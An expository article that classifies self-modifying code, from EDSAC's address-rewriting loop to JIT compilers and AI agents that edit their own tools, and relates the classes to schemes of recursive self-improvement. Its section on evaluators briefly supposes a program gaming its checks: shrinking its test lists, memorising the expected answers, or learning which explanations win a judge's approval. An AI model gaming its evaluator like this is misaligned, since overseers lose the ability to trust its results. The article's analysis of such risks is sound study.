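# Classifying Self-Modifying Code by What It Can Change, and Judging Which Kinds Carry Risk

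## What self-modifying code is

Self-modifying code is a program that changes, replaces or adds to its own instructions, either while it runs or between runs. The practice is common and as old as the modern computer. The Linux kernel overwrites parts of its own code at start-up to suit the processor. Web browsers write new machine code while a page is open. Some AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, edit the software they run on. These programs share little beyond the definition, so judging any one of them requires finding out what it can change and what determines whether a change is kept.

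Many programmers use "self-modifying code" only for deliberate changes that a program makes to its own instructions during a run. Excluding accidents is sensible, since a program that overwrites its instructions because of a bug is broken. Excluding changes that take effect only after a restart is harder to defend, because a program that edits its own files and restarts can end up in the same state as if it had edited itself in memory.

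### Instructions as numbers in memory

A programmer writes source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python. A processor runs only machine code, a series of numbers that each encode an operation (add, store, jump) and usually an address, the number of the memory location to use. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code, normally before the program runs. An interpreter works through the source code, or an intermediate form of it, and carries out each statement as it reaches it, so the only machine code running is the interpreter's own.

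Because machine code consists of numbers, a computer can keep it in the same memory as its data. Operators of ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, originally set up a problem with cables and switches. The 1945 design for its successor, EDVAC, which circulated under the name of the mathematician John von Neumann, put instructions and data together. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, argues that the motive was largely economy, since one set of mechanisms could serve both, and von Neumann found it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* traces the idea back to the abstract machine that Alan Turing described in 1936, which stores its program in memory as symbols and could therefore alter it. Haigh and colleagues are more doubtful about this link, and find few references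 to Turing's theory among people building computers in the 1940s.

When instructions and data share a writable memory, an instruction that stores a number can overwrite another instruction. In the 1945 EDVAC design, a program had to change its own instructions this way to end a loop, branch on a condition or step through a list.

### Adding up a list without an index register

Stepping through a list is the easiest of these to follow in full. *Programming the EDSAC* (Herbert, 2022) gives a complete program that does this on EDSAC, a computer that began work at Cambridge in 1949. The program adds the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are stored in memory locations 15 to 19. A loop should repeat one "add" instruction five times, but that instruction contains a single address, and each pass needs a different one. Later machines solved this with an index register, a small store inside the processor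 whose value the machine adds to the address as it carries out the instruction. EDSAC did not have one at first, so the program has to rewrite its own "add" instruction on every pass.

EDSAC's programmers called instructions "orders". In the table, the accumulator is the register in which the machine does its arithmetic.

| Location | Order | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | T13F | Clear the accumulator |
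| 1 | A14F | Add the sum so far, from location 14 |
| 2 | A15F | Add the number in location 15 |
| 3 | T14F | Store the new sum in location 14 and clear the accumulator |
| 4 | A2F | Load the order in location 2, as if it were a number |
| 5 | A12F | Add the constant 2, from location 12 |
| 6 | U2F | Write the result back over location 2 |
| 7 | S20F | Subtract the end marker, from location 20 |
| 8 | G0F | Return to location 0 if the result is negative |
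| 9 to 11 | T13F, A14F, Z0F | Clear the accumulator, load the final sum, halt |

An order has seventeen binary digits: five for the operation, one spare, ten for the address, and a last one that marks a short or a long number. The order A15F is therefore 11100 0 0000001111 0. Read as an ordinary integer, the same seventeen digits are −16,354. Adding 2 to that integer gives 11100 0 0000010000 0, which is A16F, "add the number in location 16". (The constant is 2 and not 1 because the lowest digit belongs to the length marker.)

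On the first pass the program adds 1 to the sum, turns A15F into A16F, and subtracts the end marker, which is the pattern for A20F. The result is −8, so the loop repeats. The second pass adds the 2 from location 16, and so on. After the fifth pass the sum is 15 and the order in location 2 has become A20F. Subtracting the marker now leaves zero, so the program goes on to its last three orders and halts.

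The program also cannot be rerun correctly without reloading it. If it is restarted from location 0, the answer is −16,329, because location 14 still contains 15 and the instruction at location 2 now adds the end marker as though it were an item on the list. A careful programmer would reset both locations, but the weakness is general. *Self Modifying Code* (Henry, 1989) lists the standard complaints: such code cannot be stored in read-only memory, two tasks cannot share one copy, and people find it hard to understand.

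Index registers removed most of the need for self-modifying code. The Manchester Mark 1 introduced one in 1949 and other builders copied it, which made programs smaller, faster and easier to debug, as Haigh and colleagues note. In *Re: Self-modifying code*, Firth (1989) counts two instructions to fetch one element of a list with an index register and four without.

The practice nevertheless persisted in mainframe code. Ward (2014), in *Re: Self-modifying code, Function pointers*, surveyed several million lines then in daily use at three organisations. Per million lines of executable instructions, the code contained about 8,200 instructions that the program modified in place at one organisation, 2,400 at another and 270 at the third. Many of these modifications once saved time but waste it on a modern mainframe, because the processor keeps a copy of recent instructions in fast memory and must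 reload them from main memory after a change.

### Overwriting, generating and interpreting

Address modification is a kind of overwriting, in which a program puts a new value in place of an existing instruction. One of the most common cases in Ward's survey was a switch that made a program run its set-up code only once. The switch starts as an instruction that does nothing, and on the first pass the program overwrites it with a jump past the set-up code. Debuggers, which let programmers pause a running program to inspect it, also overwrite instructions. Firth describes how some debuggers set a stopping point by replacing the instruction there with a jump into the debugger and saving the original for later. Hot patchers, which repair a program without stopping it, also rely on self-modification, and Buzzetti (2026) observes in *Smocq* that there are still few ways to prove such programs safe.

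Generating code differs from overwriting it in that the program writes new instructions into an unused stretch of memory and then jumps to them, so it need not destroy any existing instruction. Mainframe sorting programs have long done this to turn the user's sorting rules into a purpose-built inner loop of machine code. Runtime compilers, which translate a program while it runs, do it on a far larger scale. One practice can be common where the other is rare. The production code that Ward had processed was full of overwritten instructions, but he could recall only two cases in it of a program writing a block of instructions into memory and then running it.

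A program can also modify itself without changing any machine instructions, by changing data that an interpreter treats as instructions. A script that edits its own text before the interpreter reaches the next line does this, as does an AI agent that rewrites one of its Python tools. Someone who checked only the machine code would find the Python interpreter unchanged and might miss the modification. Similarly, making machine code read-only stops a program from overwriting that code, but doesn't stop it from changing a text file that the interpreter will run later.

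### Where code ends and data begins

In that last case, the interpreter never changes, so it is unclear whether the program has changed its code or only its data. The same difficulty arises in the programming language Lisp, because Lisp programs consist of the same nested lists that they work on. The expression `(+ 2 3)` is a list of three items. A Lisp program can replace the plus sign with a multiplication sign and have Lisp evaluate the result, which gives 6 instead of 5. The edited list is data until Lisp evaluates it, when it becomes code without any further change to its symbols.

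Prolog, a language for logical reasoning, blurs the line in another way. A Prolog program is a collection of facts and rules, and the built-in command `assert` adds to that collection while the program runs. Suppose a program uses `assert` to add the fact that Ann is Bob's mother. A Prolog programmer can fairly say that the program has grown by one clause, since the language treats facts and rules alike. An engineer watching the processor would say that the Prolog interpreter has added an entry to a table. Both descriptions are correct, but only the first counts the addition as a change to the code.

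Some programs can modify their own interpreters as well as themselves. *Self-modifying code* (Matthews, 1988) points to Brian Smith's work on such programs in the early 1980s. Programs that can inspect and alter themselves in this way are called "reflective", and Mitchell Wand and Daniel Friedman replied to Smith with a paper subtitled "a non-reflective description of the reflective tower".

The distinction between self-modifying programs and other programs is meaningful once we name the level of description it depends on. If only machine code counts, an agent that rewrites all of its Python tools is not self-modifying, which is absurd for most purposes. If anything that affects a program's behaviour counts, a word processor modifies itself whenever somebody changes the default font. The useful level for any given system is the one at which the behaviour in question is written down. This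 is the Python text for the agent and the orders in memory for the EDSAC program.

### Terms for the parts of a system

The EDSAC program makes the same change on every pass, and nothing checks the result. Other programs try out changes and keep some of them. For example, a program that sorts long lists of numbers might try new versions of its own sorting routine each night.

The improver is the part that proposes changes. In the sorting program it might be a few lines that make small random edits, or a language model that takes the current routine as input and writes a new one.

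The search space is the set of programs or changes that the system can try. If the improver can only flip ten on-off settings, the search space has 2<sup>10</sup> (1,024) members, few enough to test every one. If it can write any routine of up to a hundred lines, the search space is too large to list or test in full.

The evaluator determines whether a change is worth keeping. It can be a proof, a test, a measurement or a judge, either a person or another program. For the sorting program, it might be a script that runs each new version on a thousand lists, rejects any version that gets one wrong, and keeps the fastest of the rest. A version that fails only on an empty list will pass if none of the thousand lists is empty.

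A meaning-preserving change leaves a program's outputs the same for the same inputs, though the program may run faster or use less memory. Swapping one correct sorting method for another is an example. The EDSAC program's change to itself does not preserve meaning, since the program outputs 15 on the first run and −16,329 on the second. A proof can establish that a change preserves meaning, given an accurate description of the processor, whereas a test can only suggest it. Such proofs exist for real instruction sets. Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, used a theorem prover to show that a runtime compiler is correct, working from a mathematical description of the processor that accounts for code changing while it runs.

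The writable part of a system is everything the system itself can change, whether or not the designer intended it to, and the rest is the fixed part. In the sorting program, the routine is writable, while the improver and the test script are meant to be fixed. If the program has permission to alter the folder that holds the thousand test lists, the lists are writable too, and a new version might test as faster because it shortened them.

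Von Neumann's 1945 design enforced this boundary in hardware. One binary digit in each 32-digit word of memory marked the word as an instruction or as data. When a program stored a number over an instruction, the machine replaced only the last thirteen digits, which were the address. A program could point an "add" at a different number but could not turn the "add" into a jump. Later designers, including von Neumann's own group at Princeton, dropped the restriction. EDSAC didn't have it either. If location 12 had held 4,096 instead of 2, the summing program would have changed the operation itself.

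### What the phrase leaves out

A browser that compiles a page's scripts as they run is self-modifying by the definition above. So is the kind of AI agent that Nemethi describes in *Code is State*, a running process that writes a new function to solve a problem and adds the function to itself. Nemethi sees this as the end of seventy years in which source code stayed fixed while data changed. That description is roughly fair for source code, though Lisp is arguably an exception, but it was never true of machine code, as EDSAC's summing loop shows.

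The browser's compiler is meant to change code without changing what the code does, and a script on the page is not supposed to be able to edit the compiler. The agent's new function lets it do something it could not do before. If the agent can also rewrite the tools it uses to write tools, each change will affect later ones. Both programs modify their own code, so we can infer very little about danger from that fact alone.

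Both ends of this range already appear in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (Turing, 1947), a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the computer Turing was designing. He recommended "constructing an instruction and then obeying it" as a practical way to get out of a loop. Later in the talk he imagined a machine whose instructions had, after running for some time, "altered out of all recognition" while it still did worthwhile calculations, perhaps far more efficiently than before. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience. Turing said that letting it alter its own instructions supplied the mechanism, "but this of course does not get us very far". The mechanism does not determine which alterations to make or keep, and the browser and the agent differ in how those choices are made.

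## Questions that place a system in a class

Six questions help distinguish a browser's compiler from an agent that writes its own tools: what the system can write to, what every change must preserve, what the evaluator measures and whether the system can alter it, how wide the search space is, whether a kept change alters the improver, and whether the change lasts. Answering them in this order helps because early answers limit later ones. For example, if every change has to preserve meaning, the search space is small no matter how much memory the system can write to.

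### What the system can write to

The answer should be a list. For the nightly sorting program, the list includes the routine and every file, setting and region of memory that the program has permission to change.

Two systems written in the same language can differ greatly in what they can change. *Is there a recursive self-improvement hierarchy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compares four logic programs. The first can rewrite its facts, the second can also add rules, the third can also delete rules, and the fourth can also rewrite its logic. The opening post leaves open whether these are separate cases, but they are if we sort by what stays fixed. A program that can only rewrite facts can learn that Ann is Bob's mother, but one that can rewrite its logic could also change what follows from that fact.

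A commenter in the same discussion proposes a score for how freely a system could turn itself into something else. For any program the machine could run, the "emulation penalty" is the time the system needs to emulate it (imitate its behaviour step by step) by the fastest method, divided by the time the program takes when the machine runs it directly. The system's score is the largest penalty over all programs, so a lower score means more freedom. A system that can write and run assembly language, a readable form of machine code, scores 1. By the commenter's rough guess, one that writes a higher-level language scores between 10 and 100, and one that has to work everything out on an external paper tape scores in the billions or more.

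The measure can't distinguish the browser from the agent. A runtime compiler writes machine code, so it scores close to 1 if we look only at the layer it can reach, even though it only uses that access to translate. Another commenter makes roughly this point by splitting self-improvement power into the layer a process can reach (source code, machine code, logic gates and so on down to physics) and the complexity of the optimisation it can carry out there.

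### What every change must preserve

The strictest requirement, which runtime compilers work under, is that each change preserve the program's meaning. A looser one is that the new code keep passing a set of tests. An even looser one is only that the new code accept the same kinds of input as the old, so that other programs can still call it. Some experiments in evolving programs require little more than that the result runs.

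"The same outputs" can be ambiguous, so whoever sets the requirement has to state which outputs count. For example, a routine that sorts customers by surname might leave two people called Smith in order of arrival, or it might swap them. If a later step relies on the order of arrival, a replacement that swaps them doesn't preserve meaning, even though it would pass any test that checks only surnames.

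A system's class depends on what its design requires, even if the system sometimes fails to meet those requirements. A runtime compiler with a bug that makes its code give wrong answers is still a runtime compiler. Moving it to another class would hide the difference between a faulty translation and a deliberate change of behaviour.

### What the evaluator measures, and whether the system can alter it

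Measuring general ability is much harder than timing a program on a fixed set of lists. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that an improvement in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to claim that a new version of general-purpose software is better overall.

Even narrow comparisons can require many trials. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, relays an estimate from the chess programmer S. Markov that it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm with high confidence that a new version of a chess program is 1 per cent better. Turchin's example of a result is 5,050 wins to 4,950 losses. Over 10,000 games without draws, the number of wins for one of two equally strong programs has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50, so chance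 alone would give the new version at least 5,050 wins about one time in six. With four times as many games and the same share of wins, that probability falls to about one in forty. A system that tries hundreds of small changes a night and accepts them on less evidence than this will keep many that do nothing.

Evaluators also differ in the kind of justification they require. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong thread about a self-modifying program from the early 1980s, includes a reply that contrasts precise self-modification, which depends on an exact theory of the intelligence making the changes, with ad hoc self-modification, which throws together whatever works. An evaluator that requires a proof of each change is closer to the precise end, and one that accepts a better test score is closer to the ad hoc end. Most systems people run are ad hoc, because proofs about large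 programs take a lot of work and many goals are hard to state exactly.

Whether the system can alter its evaluator also depends partly on permissions. Yampolskiy leaves open whether a system that keeps improving itself must leave some portions unchanged, such as its goals or the module that verifies changes, and compares these portions to DNA that is the same across many species. But an evaluator can fail even if the system cannot write to it. If the sorting program can read its thousand test lists, a new version could store the thousand sorted answers and look them up. It would be very fast on those lists but unable to sort any others. A program cannot overwrite a human judge, but if it produces explanations along with its code, it might learn which explanations win approval.

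### How wide the search space is

Suppose an EDSAC routine has ten orders of seventeen binary digits each, and a compiler has two equivalent translations of each order. The compiler can produce 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 equivalent versions of the routine. If the ten orders form four blocks that can run in any sequence without changing the result, a program that rearranges blocks for speed has 4! = 24 sequences to try for each version, or 24,576 in all.

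If the improver can write any ten orders, whether or not they preserve meaning, the count becomes 2<sup>170</sup>, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>51</sup>. Each additional order multiplies the count by 131,072. Nearly all of these programs crash or do nothing of interest, with the few that sort a list scattered among them. The search has a single target if the evaluator rewards only sorting, but it has far more targets in a far larger space if the evaluator rewards many different abilities and only the machine's memory limits program length.

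A wide search space mainly makes the outcome harder to predict, since no one can list the candidates in advance. Size alone doesn't determine how capable the results will be, because a huge space might contain nothing better than the current program for the job, and a small one might contain a large improvement that nobody had noticed.

### Whether a kept change alters the improver

In the sorting program, a faster sorting routine normally doesn't help the script that writes the next one. It would help slightly if the script used the same routine to rank its candidates. Yampolskiy borrows the term "non-recursive optimization" from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for the usual arrangement, in which one component optimises another.

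Almost any program performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but Yampolskiy does not count this as recursive improvement because the system has not become better at improving itself. A system that designed a faster type of memory would be a different case from one that bought more of the existing type.

Evolving programs can alter the process that produces them. Williams's *Evolution of Tail-Call Optimization in a Population of Self-Hosting Compilers* describes programs that reproduce by compiling their own source code. Each program includes its own compiler, so a mutation in the compiler can affect how the program builds its offspring. In this population, a more complex and more efficient program evolved from a simpler, less efficient ancestor.

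Coding agents often partly close the loop. A contributor to *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, another forum discussion, describes self-improvement as a continuum and cites Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes most of the code used to improve itself. Some people call this an early, partial form of recursive self-improvement, though the contributor considers the loop incomplete. One reason to agree is that editing the agent's software does not by itself change the language model that proposes the edits.

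The answer also depends on where we draw the edge of the system. *Is there a recursive self-improvement hierarchy* describes two hypothetical AIs that can modify each other but not themselves. Each changes the other to get better help with its own tasks, so the pair as a whole modifies itself. Engineers commonly split an AI product into several programs that can write to one another's files, and checking each program separately can miss this kind of self-modification.

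### Whether the change lasts

A browser usually discards the machine code it generated when the user closes the page, though some browsers store it for the next visit. A program that rewrites its own source file keeps the change until someone reverses it. Lasting changes can accumulate. A closed loop needs changes to last at least until the improver makes its next proposal.

One commenter in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* proposes an AI that only proves or refutes mathematical statements, with its state reset after each run so that it can't accumulate information. To check that such a reset is complete, an engineer has to look beyond the program's own files. Suppose an agent starts every session from the same original code but also reads notes it wrote the day before. If the notes contain instructions that the agent will follow, they are a lasting change to its behaviour, so a complete reset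 has to clear them too.

### The five classes

The answers suggest five classes, which make up a working division and not a standard one.

Runtime compilers are also called just-in-time compilers. *A Brief History of Just-In-Time* surveys only software that does a nontrivial amount of translation, which leaves out programs that just copy a prepared block of code into place. Performance-driven restructuring rearranges a program, or swaps one correct routine for another, to make it faster or smaller. Narrow code search tries out new code for one job. General evolutionary learning varies and selects programs without aiming at a single job. Expert systems that design code use stored knowledge of programming to decide what to write.

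The table gives the usual answers for each class, and individual systems can differ.

| | Runtime compilers | Performance-driven restructuring | Narrow code search | General evolutionary learning | Expert systems that design code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is writable? | Machine code of the running program | Arrangement of the program and choice of routines | One routine or small program | Whole programs, sometimes with parts of the improver | Programs, sometimes with the design rules |
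| What must a change preserve? | Meaning | Meaning | Fitness for one job | Little beyond the ability to run | Whatever the design goal specifies |
| What does the evaluator measure? | How often code runs, and whether translation is worthwhile | Speed or memory use | Score on one job | Score on many jobs, or survival | Fit to a specification, or estimated worth |
| Can the system alter the evaluator? | No | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
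| How wide is the search space? | Equivalent translations | Equivalent programs | Possible programs for one job | Any program the language allows | As wide as the designer permits |
| Does a kept change alter the improver? | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, if the design rules are writable |
| Does the change persist? | Usually until the program closes | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How does the system find changes? | Fixed translation rules | Trial and measurement | Trial | Trial | Knowledge of programming |

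The first question in using the table is how the system finds its changes. If it works out what to write from knowledge of programming, it is an expert system that designs code. Otherwise, the next question is whether every change must preserve the code's meaning. If so, the system is a runtime compiler when it translates code during the run, and a case of performance-driven restructuring when it tries different arrangements and keeps the better ones. If changes can alter meaning, a system with one fixed job is a narrow code search, and one with an open-ended range of jobs is a general evolutionary learner. The answers on altering the improver and on persistence don't determine the class. Two narrow code searches can differ on both, which is a reason to record these answers separately.

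The nightly sorting program is a narrow code search if its improver makes random edits and its evaluator runs tests. If the evaluator instead requires a proof that each new version gives the same outputs as the old one, the program belongs under performance-driven restructuring, even though the improver is unchanged. If a language model writes the new versions, the program starts to resemble an expert system, although it still relies on tests to identify the good ideas.

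The search space widens from runtime compilers to restructuring, then to narrow search, and then to general evolutionary learning. A compiler chooses among translations that its rules guarantee to be equivalent. Restructuring also allows different arrangements and methods. Narrow search drops the requirement of equivalence, and general learning is no longer limited to a single job. This order reflects what each class permits, and individual systems can be exceptions. For example, a narrow search over ten on-off settings has only 1,024 candidates, fewer than many compilers consider.

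The answers about the improver follow less of a pattern, because a system can have a very small search space and still have a partly closed loop. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* notes that people already use compilers in limited forms of recursive self-improvement. A compiler written in the language it compiles can compile itself, and if it has become better at producing fast code, the new copy will also run faster.

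### Trial and knowledge

Expert systems that design code differ from the other classes in how they search. They could work in any of these search spaces, so they don't extend the same sequence. Yampolskiy similarly distinguishes two ways to discover improvements. A brute-force system considers every possible string of source code up to some length and selects one it can prove is an improvement. The other kind of system uses some scientific competence to engineer and test its own replacement.

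Brute force will find a better program within its limits if one exists and the proof is available, but the search takes far too long. At a billion candidates a second, going through every ten-order EDSAC program would take about 5 × 10<sup>34</sup> years. Someone who knows how to program can write a ten-line routine in a few minutes while considering almost none of the alternatives. Knowledge therefore makes a wide search space usable, and a system with enough of it could make large changes that a blind search would never reach. For Yampolskiy, the fundamental open problem in the field is whether a system of any ability can deliberately invent a more capable one.

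The distinction between trial and knowledge is blurry. Evolutionary search does much better than brute force because it builds on candidates that have already scored well, and its designers often add a little programming knowledge by restricting mutations to those that produce valid code. Compilers contain a great deal of programming knowledge, written by experts over decades, but they don't decide what the program should do. A system belongs with the expert systems when it also uses its knowledge to help decide what the program should do.

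### How published schemes sort the same systems

Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels. Self-modification changes code without improving it, typically to disguise the code so that it is harder to reverse engineer or to hide a virus from detection software. Weak self-improvement tunes a program's performance, as genetic algorithms do, but is unlikely to produce a fundamentally more capable algorithm. Strong or recursive self-improvement makes the system better at improving itself, and could replace the original algorithm with a completely different approach several times over.

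He describes this as sorting by degree of self-modification, though the levels differ mainly in what the modification achieves. This is reasonable for studying how far improvement might go, but less useful for deciding what to check in a system that nobody has run yet. EDSAC's summing loop falls in the bottom level with the viruses, because it rewrites an instruction without improving anything. A runtime compiler that speeds up a web page would share the middle level with a genetic algorithm, even though the two differ enormously in what they can change.

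Turchin sorts self-improvement by which part of an AI improves: its hardware, learning, code or goals, with about thirty sublevels. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement*, another draft of the paper, lists six main levels, so the exact number matters little. He separates the levels because returns diminish within each one but could multiply across them. Doubling a system's performance in one way and tripling it in another makes it six times as good. He therefore argues that an AI could reach a mild form of superintelligence without any recursion. All five classes in the table fall mostly within his code level, so his scheme is too coarse to tell a compiler from an evolutionary learner. It does cover routes to greater capability that a classification of self-modifying code leaves out, such as acquiring more hardware.

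A third approach sorts systems by how much care they need. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) recommends that commercial developers match their safety work to the AI's ability to improve itself, its current intelligence, its expected future intelligence and the computing power devoted to it. These are scales, not classes, and Yudkowsky gives no rule for combining them. A compiler running on thousands of servers would rank high on computing power and close to zero on the other three, and would presumably need very little of the care he had in mind.

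Two of these schemes differ widely on Eurisko, the program that the 2009 thread hoped to rebuild. Douglas Lenat wrote it to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb for solving problems, and it could also modify its existing ones. Yudkowsky's example of "a recursively self-improving system" is an imagined primitive AI built along Eurisko's lines, and he counts each new heuristic, better heuristic, successful adjustment or discovery as a self-improvement. Fourteen years later, Yampolskiy writes that no working recursively self-improving software is known to exist. That puts Eurisko on a lower level of his scheme, most likely among the weak self-improvers.

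Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy could agree on how Eurisko worked and still differ on the label. Yudkowsky applies it because Eurisko's heuristics could alter the heuristics that would guide later changes. Yampolskiy reserves it for systems whose improvements continue and grow more substantial over time. Eurisko met the first criterion only in part, since Lenat protected a kernel of its code from modification, and its improvements did not keep growing. Some people now apply the label more broadly, to any case where AI automates AI research, even if the work is largely curating data and tuning parameters. Classifying systems by what they can change does not require settling the label's meaning first, because under both Yudkowsky's and Yampolskiy's definitions Eurisko belongs with the expert systems that design code.

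## Runtime compilers

Runtime compilation, or just-in-time (JIT) compilation, changes a program's form while it runs but must preserve its meaning. No program strictly needs it, since an interpreter could do the same job more slowly. *A Brief History of Just-In-Time* treats JIT compilation purely as a way to save time and memory.

An interpreter starts immediately but must analyse a statement again each time it runs. A compiler does that work once, which delays the start. Most programs spend most of their time in a small part of their code, so a system can interpret everything at first and compile only the parts that run most often. Adaptive FORTRAN, which Hansen described in 1974, kept a counter for each block of code and optimised a block further whenever its count passed a threshold. Its programs reportedly performed better overall than conventionally compiled ones, though not in every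 case.

### From the first call to compiled code

Suppose a web page contains the JavaScript function `function add(a, b) { return a + b }`. The plus sign adds numbers but joins pieces of text, and the function doesn't specify which kind of value `a` and `b` will be, so the interpreter has to check both values on every call.

While it does so, it records which kinds of value have turned up. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that keeps this record as a few bits for each instruction, covering whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, lists, and everything else. The engine compiles a function after 200 calls to it or 200 passes around one of its loops. Counting loop passes matters because a page might call a function only once but spend a minute inside it. In that case the engine switches to the compiled code in the middle of the loop.

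If `add` has only received whole numbers, the compiler writes a single integer addition and leaves out the code for joining text. Before the addition, it inserts a guard for each value, which is a short check that the value is a whole number. After the addition, it checks that the result is not too large. Most of the speed comes from what the compiler leaves out. SafeJIT doesn't translate instructions that the interpreter has never reached, and puts a jump back to the interpreter in their place. On a test program that finds prime numbers, this raised the speed-up from 1.3 times to about 20.

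Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, uses guards for objects too. V8's *Maglev*, a post about one of the engine's compilers, gives the example of reading a field `x` from an object `o`. If `o` has had the same layout every time so far, the compiled code checks the layout and then reads the field from a fixed position. Later operations on `o` can skip the check if nothing in between could have changed the layout. Other assumptions need no guard. If a global variable hasn't changed since the program set it, the compiler can copy its value into the machine code, as long as the engine discards that code when the variable changes.

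If the page then calls `add("2", 3)`, the first guard fails, because the compiled code has no instructions for text. The compiled code puts the current values back where the interpreter reads them and returns to the interpreter at the same instruction, which produces the text "23". This fallback is called deoptimisation. SafeJIT then discards the compiled function, records that the function has received text, and compiles a more general version once the function is being called often again. After eight such failures, or a different limit if the user has set one, SafeJIT permanently stops compiling the function and leaves it to the interpreter.

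Hölzle, Chambers and Ungar introduced deoptimisation in *Debugging Optimized Code with Dynamic Deoptimization* (1992) so that programmers could pause an optimised program and see it behave exactly as the source code describes. According to a survey by Yee, optimisation later became its main use. Deoptimisation lets a compiler make assumptions that will sometimes be wrong, because it can always return to unoptimised code when they fail.

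### When compiling pays

Suppose that interpreting a function takes 100 nanoseconds (ns) per call, running the compiled version takes 10 ns per call, and compiling takes 900,000 ns. For *n* calls, interpreting takes 100*n* ns in total, while compiling first takes 900,000 + 10*n* ns. The two totals are equal when 90*n* = 900,000, which is at 10,000 calls, when both are one millisecond. Compiling first is faster for any larger number of calls. For 1,000 calls, it takes about nine times as long as interpreting. For a million calls, it takes 10.9 milliseconds instead of 100.

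The engine cannot predict how many times a function will be called. If it compiled every function at the first call, a function that ran once would take 900,010 ns instead of 100. If it interprets the first 10,000 calls and then compiles, the worst case is a function that is hardly used again after compilation, which takes about 1.9 million ns. The best choice would take 1 million ns if the number of calls were known in advance. Waiting until the break-even point therefore always takes less than twice the shortest possible time, however many calls there are.

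Adding a second compiler that compiles faster lets the program start saving time after fewer calls. If this compiler takes 90,000 ns and its code runs in 20 ns a call, the time saved makes up for the compile time after 1,125 calls. The slower compiler then saves only a further 10 ns a call, so it needs another 90,000 calls to make up for its own compile time. V8 arranges three JavaScript compilers this way. Maglev, the middle one, takes roughly ten times as long to compile as Sparkplug, the simplest, and a tenth as long as TurboFan, the most thorough.

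On a desktop computer, V8 by default compiles a function with Maglev after 400 calls and with TurboFan after 3,000, according to the *Overview* in V8pedia, an unofficial guide to the engine. It raises these thresholds for long functions, which take longer to compile. The thresholds are well below 10,000 because the real times differ from those in the calculation, and because V8 does some compiling on another processor thread while the page keeps running.

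### What can change and what has to stay

The compiler can choose different instructions, reorder them, move values from memory into registers, and drop a check that could never fail, as long as the outputs stay the same. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual exact condition, called refinement. For every input on which the old code has a defined result, the new code must give that result. Where the language leaves the result undefined, as C does for division by zero, the new code may do anything. JavaScript defines a result for nearly everything, including division by zero, so its compilers have little of this freedom.

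A runtime compiler is meant to preserve a program's output, with one small exception: running time doesn't count as an output. A script can read the clock, detect that it is running faster, and behave differently. A more useful example is a chess program that searches for ten seconds per move. Once compiled, it will search further ahead in that time and probably play better, even though the compiler has preserved the meaning of every function.

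Such speedups soon reach a limit. V8 runs 4.35 times as fast with TurboFan as with the interpreter alone on JetStream, a set of mostly computational tests, but only a little over 1.5 times as fast on Speedometer, which imitates people using web pages. Pages spend much of their time on work outside the compiled JavaScript, and no compiler can speed that up. Compiling the chess program a second time also gains less, because the first compilation has already removed most of the waste.

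Runtime compilation also can't change what the program does. A page that sorts a list will still sort it after a year of compilation, and it won't gain the ability to read email. The compiler's translation rules are fixed too. The interpreter's records can affect which code the compiler produces next, but they can't change those rules, so compiling code doesn't make the compiler any better at improving it.

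### Checking that the meaning stays the same

All of this depends on the compiled code behaving the same way as the original program. The easiest check is to run the same program twice, once interpreted and once compiled, and compare the outputs. Ebner's project ran eleven test programs through SafeJIT in four modes, including one that compiled on the first call, and compared every output with that of Node.js, which is built on V8. It also ran 204 hostile inputs, such as code nested 200,000 levels deep, to see whether any would crash the engine. Tests like these are good at catching mistakes that affect many inputs but will probably miss one that affects a single input.

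For example, a compiler might replace division by two with a faster operation that shifts the binary digits one place to the right. The results agree for positive whole numbers. In C, however, −3 divided by 2 gives −1 because the language drops the fraction, while the shift gives −2 on ordinary processors. The replacement would pass a test suite that had no negative odd numbers.

Translation validation compares the code before and after each change, and tries either to prove that the new code refines the old or to find an input that shows it doesn't. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) recounts that Pnueli and colleagues introduced the approach with a translator from the Signal language to C. Validation doesn't require knowing how the compiler produced its output, so it can be used to check a compiler that nobody has proved correct.

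Alive2, the standard validator for the widely used LLVM compiler framework, searches for counterexamples. It can run out of time on complex arithmetic, handles only one size of number at a time, and checks loops only up to a fixed number of passes. Liao and colleagues avoid these limits by having a language model write proofs that the proof checker Lean then verifies. Of 148 code changes, their system proved all 74 valid ones correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. These were changes that a compiler makes before a program runs. A browser would struggle to use the method while running a program, because the user would have to wait for the proof, but compiler developers can use it to check a general rule before they add the rule to a runtime compiler.

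The most demanding check is a proof about the compiler itself that covers every program it could receive. Myreen's verified compiler for x86 was an early example, but it made no assumptions about types, so it needed no guards. In *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT*, Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie (2022) extended such proofs to a compiler that speculates and falls back. They reused parts of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Their proof shows that compiled code keeps the program's meaning, but it assumes that the last step, from assembly language to the bytes in memory, is correct.

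Ebner's SafeJIT covers that last step but proves a weaker result. Its theorem is about the finished executable file, run instruction by instruction on mathematical models of two kinds of processor. It guarantees that, whatever JavaScript the user supplies, the engine never crashes, accesses memory without permission, or runs code that it hasn't properly installed. This applies to the interpreter, the compiler and all the machine code the compiler could generate. The theorem doesn't guarantee correct results. A faulty compiler that treated text as a whole number could compute nonsense and still satisfy the theorem, because the result would be a valid whole number.

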